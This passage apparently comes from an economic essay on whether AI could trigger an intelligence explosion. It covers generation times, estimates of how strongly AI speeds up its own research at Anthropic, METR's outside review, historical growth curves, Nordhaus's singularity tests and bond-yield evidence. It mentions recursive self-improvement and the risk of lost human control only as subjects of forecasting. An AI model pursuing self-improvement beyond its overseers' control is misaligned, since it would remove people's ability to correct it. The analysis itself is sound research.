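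The conclusion depends most on the first assumption, and the last is the hardest to check. In the earlier example with a single technology and a first doubling that takes 12 months, an r of 1.05 crosses the threshold but makes each doubling only 3% shorter than the last, which puts the singularity 31 years away. Bringing it within six years requires a stronger feedback loop, a faster start, or both.

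Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The task model can illustrate how fast that might be. With r = 1.3, each doubling of technology requires 1.7 times as much effort as the last, so effort has to rise by more than 70% per doubling for progress to accelerate. If the elasticity is 0.5 and AI labour is so abundant that only human work is scarce, effort is inversely proportional to the square of the number of tasks people have to cover. If they have to cover 10% fewer tasks, effort rises by 23%, and the next doubling takes 38% longer than the last. If they have to cover 23% fewer, effort rises by about 70%, which keeps the pace constant. An explosion therefore requires AI to take over more than 23% of the remaining human tasks every time technology doubles.

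Davidson and colleagues differ most from Jones and Tonetti in how they treat the pace of automation. Both accept that ideas get harder to find and that scarce tasks can limit growth. Jones and Tonetti let machines take over tasks at a pace derived from history, and in their most extreme case growth explodes around 2060. Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen once software research is fully automated. The two results are compatible because the first mostly concerns how long the last tasks take to automate, and the second concerns what happens afterward. A forecaster has to estimate how long that automation will take before using the second result.

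### How long one round of improvement takes

Growth models like these usually treat feedback as continuous, as though each small improvement immediately fed back into research. In practice, developers must train, test and deploy a new AI system before it can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that a finite-time singularity depends on it.

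If every generation takes a year, only twenty fit into twenty years. Each adds a finite amount to technology, however large, so the total after twenty years is also finite. The same holds if generations take a month or a minute, provided they never get shorter than some minimum.

A singularity requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, which the essay calls the Zeno condition. Chalmers's example of computing speed meets this condition because each doubling takes half as long as the last. If generations instead take one year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. The only other requirement is that capability grows past every limit, and adding the same small amount each generation is enough for that. If generation times shrink too slowly, no increase in the size of the steps can produce a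 singularity.

In the earlier equation with p = 1.5, technology becomes infinite in year 20 if improvements arrive continuously. If they arrive once a year instead, technology reaches only 53 in year 20, about 5,900 in year 25 and about six quadrillion in year 30, and it is finite at every date. This growth is still faster than any exponential, so it would be extreme even without a singularity.

Growth can also accelerate without a singularity in continuous time, for example if the rate of improvement is proportional to A times its logarithm. But this happens only in a narrow range of cases between ordinary exponential growth and a singularity. When feedback takes time, it becomes the normal result, because generation times probably cannot shrink to zero.

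Some improvement loops can take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software around it. But such changes affect only a small part of what makes a system capable, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Designing a better training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these loops but still reach a minimum length for each.

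The essay therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. Progress would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI took over more of the work, generations would get shorter and growth would accelerate. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, it would level off as the systems approached a limit, perhaps the best that neural networks can do or only the best that the available training data allow.

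This objection removes the infinity from the model by Davidson and colleagues, but it does less to weaken their practical conclusion. As Sandberg argued, an equation can describe growth well for years before it stops applying. The essay itself warns that progress could be dangerously fast even if AI made research only ten times faster and the growth rate never rose again, since each year would bring a decade's advances. But the equation must already have stopped working by the date it gives for a singularity. Knowing how far technology would get before then requires the minimum generation time, which a condition on r does not supply.

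The essay also partly avoids the disputes over scales that trouble Chalmers and Thorstad. The choice of scale may affect whether AI is accelerating, as the chess ratings showed, but it does not affect whether AI is heading for a singularity, because if a quantity grows past every limit by some date, so does its logarithm. Measures with a ceiling are an exception. If the average time between a system's mistakes goes to infinity, its reliability only reaches 100%, and it may still be unable to do anything harder. Similarly, the length of task that a system can complete could become infinite while the system still lacked creativity or learned far more slowly than a person.

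No measurement over a limited period can prove that a singularity is coming, which is a problem for anyone hoping to settle the question with a single parameter. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continued in the same way, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but would never reach infinity. Conversely, a process that is growing slowly today could still reach a singularity if the feedback became strong enough later. An r above one is evidence for an explosion only to the extent that r will stay above one as technology improves. The essay proposes that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long each round of training takes, since a company can read that off a calendar, while r has to be estimated from rough and noisy data.

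## How strong the feedback is inside AI research

People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it disagree first about how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected strong feedback, while Thorstad thinks bottlenecks and the increasing difficulty of new discoveries will keep it weak. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that the feedback is 60% as strong as it would need to be for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

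Two of the nine authors work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In a METR research note, these two avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for fully automated research. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up with no growth in human researchers, computing power or any other outside input.

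### Three elasticities in a loop

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI gets more research done, and more research produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give each of these steps an elasticity and multiply the three:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

Like k in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, the product has to be above one for progress to accelerate without outside help.

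The return to research, r in the previous section, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when cumulative research effort rises by 1%. Algorithms are twice as efficient if developers need half the computing power to train a model to the same level.

The response of research effort to capability is how much more research a laboratory does, with the same staff and chips, when its AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three elasticities to measure. The remaining one is how much more capable a model becomes when developers train it with better algorithms and the same computing power.

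They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and they treat each extra point as the same proportional gain in capability. The product here doesn't depend on the choice of scale, which caused a lot of trouble for Chalmers and Thorstad. If Epoch AI made its points half as large, each point would bring half as much extra research, but better algorithms would add twice as many points.

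### From 15% to 9%

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research, r, at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, the main phase of training a language model, triples every year. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, since staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

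The estimate of how strongly capability responds to computing power comes from comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them. Ten times the computing power goes with about 15 more points on the index, an elasticity of 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling computing power.

With these two numbers, the loop strength reaches one when the response of research effort is about 0.15:

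1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1

One more point on the index would therefore have to increase research output by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. Studies at the time had not shown that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of roughly 0.6.

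Feedback of that strength would still speed up progress a great deal. An initial 1% gain leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If staff and computing power keep growing at their usual rates, progress eventually becomes about two and a half times as fast as it would be without the feedback. But progress would slow down if staff and computing power stopped growing. AI could therefore greatly speed up a laboratory's research without the acceleration being close to self-sustaining.

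### How far the estimate could move

The two METR authors call the calibration "very loose", and the return to research shows why. Ho and colleagues' tripling covers only pretraining. Other researchers have estimated that efficiency improves 3.5-fold or tenfold a year when they count everything developers do to improve a model. Gundlach and colleagues, who looked only at pretraining, put the gain at 2.5-fold for the largest models. If research effort triples every year in each case, the results are:

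| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research needed per point | Loop strength at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

With the highest of these published estimates, the feedback is already strong enough.

Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its research budget goes to this. If running AI took up a tenth of the budget and grew 100-fold in a year, total effort would grow about 4.3-fold instead of threefold, and r would fall to about 0.8. The method also becomes less reliable as feedback gets stronger, because dividing one growth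 rate by the other works only while both are fairly steady.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025), who studied past progress in software and AI algorithms. Both groups found that past advances are not enough to keep progress accelerating when the number of researchers stays the same. Their findings do not settle what happens when AI does the research.

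The 9% figure is weaker still. It relies on a poll that Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself*. In March 2026, 130 employees on its research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its best model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The calculation also mixes two models, because the 16 points are for Opus 4.8 but the poll was about Mythos Preview.

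A more serious problem is that research effort includes experiments as well as people's work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If people account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%. That is 3% per point, which lowers the loop strength to 0.2.

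Another method also suggests a low number. A 2023 study of the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer implies that one extra point is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. The effect on research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. Even at the top of that range, a laboratory would have to spend half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. However, the study is old, and no laboratory publishes the share it spends.

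These corrections mostly lower the estimate, but two others raise it. First, the calculation leaves out the economic loop, in which more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. AI companies already benefit from this loop. Second, the 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If AI had made Anthropic's researchers only 1.5 times as productive after the first ten of the 16 points, the last six points would have added nearly 18% each, which is above the threshold.

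The estimate therefore gives Thorstad some support for the recent past, but a modest change in one input would reverse it.

### Whether more labour can make up for scarce computing power

Most of the computing power that laboratories use for research goes into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training runs of its models, and the rest for experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. If AI supplies unlimited researchers but the supply of chips does not grow, the researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

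How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental computing power. Suppose the two have equal weight, and the number of chips is fixed:

| Increase in effective labour | Research output, elasticity of 0.5 | Research output, elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | no ceiling |

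When the elasticity is 0.5, raising productivity from four times to 12 times the baseline increases research output by only about 15%, so the feedback loop weakens just as AI becomes most useful. When the elasticity is 2, the same improvement more than doubles output.

In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from how laboratories responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. Besides poor data, a major difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If a test on a small model shows what will work on a large one, clever researchers can get a lot out of a fixed stock of chips. But if they have to test every idea at close to full size, they can run only a few experiments, however clever they are.

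The best evidence would come from a laboratory that gave randomly chosen teams more labour or computing power, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling researchers alone helped very little but doubling both helped a lot, computing power would be a bottleneck.

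Training runs may be a bottleneck too. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the possible bottleneck with an extreme model in which better algorithms help only until they match the available computing power. If computing power stays at 100 units, raising algorithmic efficiency from 10 to 100 makes AI ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect.

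They also give a reason to doubt this model. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their next run to be larger. If computing power stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some university researchers already do. We cannot tell from past data how well that search would go, because no leading laboratory has had to rely on it.

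### Acceleration that stays narrow or fades

Even a loop strength above one would not guarantee a transformed economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce goods and services. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at making training code run faster while hardly improving at running a hospital.

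Whether broad capabilities accelerate along with algorithms depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to them. Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the absolute rate of improvement by 1.2%, so that efficiency grows at a rising percentage rate. If the same gain also shrinks the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the net figure is 0.9%. Because this is below 1%, the percentage growth rate of broad capabilities falls over time, even though that of algorithmic efficiency rises.

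Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend beyond AI research to other work that a computer can check easily, such as mathematics and much of programming. Some advances would still spill over into other areas. For example, a system optimized only for a benchmark score might discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

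An acceleration could also be a temporary "growth spurt", because AI helps with some parts of building a model more than others. The parts it cannot improve become bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described, so progress looks rapid at first, then stalls until AI or people start improving those parts.

Some algorithms also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in speeding up existing code, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model.

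An experiment by Cunningham and three other researchers provides some evidence of this pattern. They had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The curve of the agents' progress comes from a single run, so it illustrates how a growth spurt might end but is weak evidence of how often that would happen.

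Anthropic got very different results on a similar task. It asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The results could differ because Anthropic's starting code left a lot of room for improvement, while the NanoGPT programmers had already found most of the possible speedups. Much of AI research may be more like NanoGPT, since well-paid people have worked on it for years.

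### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence on how much AI research is already automated comes from the companies that sell AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far Claude had automated the company's research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, AI "leads" the work, which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

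According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic produced these figures from a sample of about 15,000 tasks in its July 2026 work records and internal messages, which it sorted into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then assigned the level, so Anthropic was using its own product to assess that product.

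The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. On a generous reading, it still shows automation on the scale an explosion would require. In the task model from the previous section, with a return to research of one and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, AI has to automate 29% of the remaining human tasks each time algorithmic efficiency doubles. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles in under eight months, so automating a quarter of the tasks in six months would be just fast enough. But at AL4 people still supervise the tasks, which takes up scarce human time.

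The time people need to review code is already a constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such losses in a model of the feedback loop, in which only part of the potential gain from better AI survives the whole development process, and that part speeds up research only after a delay. A laboratory that judged the loop by how much code its AI wrote would overestimate both the loop's strength and its speed.

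Anthropic also reports that its models are getting better at choosing what to do next, which many people regard as the last human advantage. It collected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models for a better next step. A separate Claude judged that Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. Because Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen badly, the test shows improvement between models, not that Claude has better judgement than researchers.

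In another experiment, Anthropic's agents worked on how to get a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results for about $18,000, whereas two researchers had closed 23% in a week. This is consistent with narrow capability, since the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

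OpenAI had already said that people still set its research priorities. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute, published on 30 November 2026, reports the same of AI companies in general and adds that people judge which results to pursue. Outside studies of AI as a researcher have had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which experts rated AI's research ideas favorably against people's, and another in which four attempts at autonomous research showed weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

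None of this shows how much AI has contributed to recent progress. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* points out that Anthropic did not separate the effect of the feedback loop from the effects of more computing power, more data and human research. In May 2026, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers more productive, but probably not enough to explain Mythos Preview's leap in ability.

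### An outside look at Anthropic

METR tried to separate these causes in the autumn of 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

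The main evidence is a version of the capabilities index that Anthropic maintains for its own models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It also saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

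Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when one includes other companies' models. Three of Anthropic's models in the data were unreleased. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. He adds that six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

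For the pace of AI progress to double, the pace of research has to more than double. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance does not directly give Anthropic more chips or data, so research has to provide the whole speed-up. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, if algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year and training computing power growing about 4.5-fold, efficiency would now have to rise about 40-fold a year to double the pace. That would be an extraordinary contribution from AI, which is a reason to wonder whether a point on the index still means what it used to, especially since many of the benchmarks consist of tasks with clear answers.

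Employees' estimates of their own productivity have also risen. Those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model scores no more than five points above Mythos 5, their estimates rose by at least 15% per point, enough to reach the threshold. However, these figures come from informal polls and interviews and have the same faults as the earlier survey.

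Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is sceptical partly because Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the details could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

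Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July already had, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

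Even if METR is right about the doubling, Anthropic may still be below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. With staff and computing power growing as before, a loop strength of only 0.5 would eventually double the pace of progress and then hold it there. A loop strength above one would also double the pace, but the pace would then keep rising. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and this is one reason. The two cases could be told apart if the growth of Anthropic's staff and computing power slowed, because progress would then slow too at a loop strength of 0.5 but keep getting faster at a loop strength above one.

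## What growth data and asset prices say about an explosion

METR's evidence of faster progress comes from inside one company. An acceleration large enough to transform the economy should eventually appear in output. It might appear earlier in the prices of long-term assets, because investors try to anticipate such changes.

### The long record of growth

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson divides history into eras of roughly steady growth. He estimates that the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, that the farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and that the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Growth therefore became roughly 250 times faster with farming, then 60 times faster again with industry.

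If another change of era brought a similar jump, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson writes "a week to a month", which is faster than his own ratios imply.) There might be little warning, because if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, growth would go from first visibly exceeding normal fluctuations to doubling the economy every year in only about three years. Ordinary growth figures today are therefore weak evidence about the early 2030s.

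Hanson warns that his estimates become more speculative the further back they go. His growth rate for hunter-gatherers comes from two population figures, 10,000 and 4 million, and an assumption of steady growth between them. He also observes that the economy doubled nine times in the first era, seven in the second and ten so far in the third, so we might be overdue for another jump, but three numbers are too few to support that forecast. His causal argument is better. Most industries are too small a part of the economy for an innovation in one of them to speed up everything, but wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace human labour would affect nearly all of it.

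In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman instead fitted a single curve to the same kind of data, using estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and letting the growth rate depend on the size of the economy. Growth was faster when the world economy was larger, which gives a hyperbolic curve of the same type as the p = 1.5 column in the opening section. His median date for infinite output was 2047, whereas steady growth of 2% a year would never reach it. Roodman took the result as a sign that the process is unstable and did not expect output to become infinite.

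The curve fits recent decades badly. With p = 1.5 and a singularity in 2047, growth should have risen from about 2% a year in 1950 to 4.5% in 2003, and to more than 9% by 2026. But Hanson notes that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003. It is about 3% today. Roodman's model includes random shocks, so one bad decade would not refute it, but this shortfall has lasted much longer than a decade.

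The usual explanation is that a feedback loop broke. For most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. Then people in richer countries began having fewer children, which is also why von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population failed. AI could restore the loop if extra output paid for extra artificial researchers. The historical record shows what such a loop can do, but whether AI will restore it depends on how much of the research AI can do.

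Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* examines whether extrapolating past growth gives a strong reason to dismiss Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a roughly 50% chance that, by 2050, AI will make world output grow by 20–30% a year. It probably doesn't, because the forecast depends on how far back the data go. Extrapolating from the last 150 years gives steady growth, while extrapolating from the last 12,000 gives an explosion.

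### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus tested the American economy for signs of a singularity, in a paper first circulated in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021. His tests cover two ways rapid progress in computing could speed up growth.

On the demand side, Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of consumption since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest generally lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. A shift toward whatever improves fastest would have raised growth, but it could not have caused a singularity, because total consumption cannot keep growing faster than its fastest-growing part.

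The supply side is different because capital can produce more capital. If the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour is above one, firms shift towards computers and software as these improve. They invest the output in more computers and software, and eventually the economy consists almost entirely of information capital making information capital. In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, capital improves by 10% a year and the number of workers is constant. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise, by 200% a year in year 80, although nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

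He derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data up to about 2015:

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one | Unclear: it is close to one |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes: by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
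| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, although the share of computers had recently fallen |
| Productivity speeds up outside information technology, if official figures miss the benefits of computers | No |

Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reaches when capital's share of income passes 80%. If the trend since 2000 continued, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. He also extended the trend in information capital, which put the singularity more than a century away. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

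He calls this kind of projection primitive, and his own model shows how sensitive it is to the elasticity. For capital's share to rise from 40% to 80%, effective capital per worker, which counts both quantity and quality, must grow nearly 8,000-fold if the elasticity is 1.25 but only 36-fold if it is 2. The data could not reliably distinguish the true elasticity from 1, at which capital's share would never rise.

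The tests don't give a probability either. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter tentatively guessed that Nordhaus would put the chance of a singularity before 2100 at 10% or less.

A larger limitation is that Nordhaus deliberately models computers replacing labour in production, not AI speeding up research. If AI took over research first, technology could accelerate while capital's share of income was still normal. His tests are good evidence that the American economy was not close to the kind of singularity he modelled, but they could easily miss the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

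### The same indicators in 2025 and 2026

Investment has changed most since Nordhaus ran his tests. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. This spending equaled 3.3% of American private fixed investment in 2022 and 7.1% in 2025, and company forecasts imply 13.7% in 2026. The comparison is approximate because the firms' spending is worldwide and includes things like warehouses.

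This makes Nordhaus's test of information capital look more positive, but he measured the stock of capital rather than yearly spending. AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete in about four years, so firms must spend a lot to maintain a modest stock. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, AI capital was 0.9% of total capital before the boom. It will be about 2.5% if firms spend as much as expected through 2027 and other capital stays the same.

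Output growth has not yet departed from its historical trend. American GDP grew by 2.2% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, and AI investment accounted for about a fifth of that. Building a data centre adds to GDP before the centre makes anyone more productive, so even that fifth is weak evidence of acceleration.

### The interest-rate test

Investors can react to an expected explosion before it shows up in growth data. In a forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people who expected transformative AI soon would save less, because they would have little reason to save for a future in which they expected to be either much richer or dead. With fewer people willing to lend, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise.

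The standard formula, which economists call the Ramsey rule, is

real interest rate = ρ + θ × g

Here ρ is time preference, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption is g, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. When θ is one, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With ρ at 1% and θ at one, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction has the same effect as a higher ρ, so a 5% chance each year adds about five percentage points to the interest rate.

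Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when the post was written, so the three concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

The test works only if higher expected growth raises real interest rates, but earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used better data, including yields on inflation-linked bonds in four countries and professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, and growth never came near 30% over that period, so the result may not extend to an explosion.

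They prefer bonds to shares as evidence because AI's effect on share prices is ambiguous. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing.

Real rates have risen since the post. Wachter and Wachter use a yield of 2.7% on 30-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds in the spring of 2026, which is still far below 31%. Haver Analytics' *The Real Rate Has Turned* (2026) forecasts that real rates will stay higher in many countries. AI is only one possible cause. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about AI's effect on interest rates, alongside arguments about other influences such as tariffs.

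### How much a low yield rules out

A low yield rules out much less than the formula suggests, because investors may think an explosion possible but unlikely. Suppose they think growth will be 2% a year for ten years and might then jump to 30% for the next 20. With the same ρ and θ as before, the yield on a 30-year bond would be:

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
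| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

If growth jumps, investors become hundreds of times richer and care little about a bond's payment. A 10% chance of that happening within 30 years therefore lowers the price of a 30-year bond by about 10%, which raises its annual yield by only a third of a percentage point. A 10% chance of extinction in the same period would have almost the same effect.

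Nobody knows ρ precisely enough to detect such a small difference. A yield of 2.7% implies no chance of an explosion if ρ is 1%, but a chance of about 6% if ρ is 0.5%. Long-term rates are therefore decent evidence that investors as a group do not consider an explosion likely in the next couple of decades, but poor evidence that they have dismissed the possibility.

Investors could also be wrong, and those who see the mistake may not correct prices. Someone who expects an explosion can borrow long-term or bet against bonds, but if the explosion comes, most of the profit arrives when the investor is already rich or dead. The profit is useful only if other investors change their minds before the explosion.

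Other objections concern saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring more of what people already buy, or things that nobody can buy yet. People might save more, not less, if they expected AI to produce a treatment that added decades to their lives.

People might also save to own part of the AI economy. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households whose share of future AI labour depends on their wealth when the technology arrives. Interest rates still rise substantially beforehand in this model, so this motive for saving does not necessarily invalidate the interest-rate test.

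Government bond yields include compensation for the risk that the government will not pay. Faster growth would make American debt easier to repay, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in rates. That is enough to cancel the rise shown in the table above for a 10% chance of an explosion.

The most puzzling evidence comes from daily bond prices. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines American bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-linked bonds, fell around the releases. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasts on the site Metaculus moved to an earlier date for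 general AI. In the simplest version of the theory, faster progress should have raised yields.

A standard model, taken literally, implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that comes to 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. Investors are unlikely to have become that pessimistic about growth while they were investing heavily in AI. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI might enrich people who save a lot and want safe assets, or it might make government debt safer. They cannot tell which is right, but their results suggest that investors treat AI as relevant to the whole economy. The results also make the level of interest rates harder to use as a forecast, since good news about AI may push rates down.

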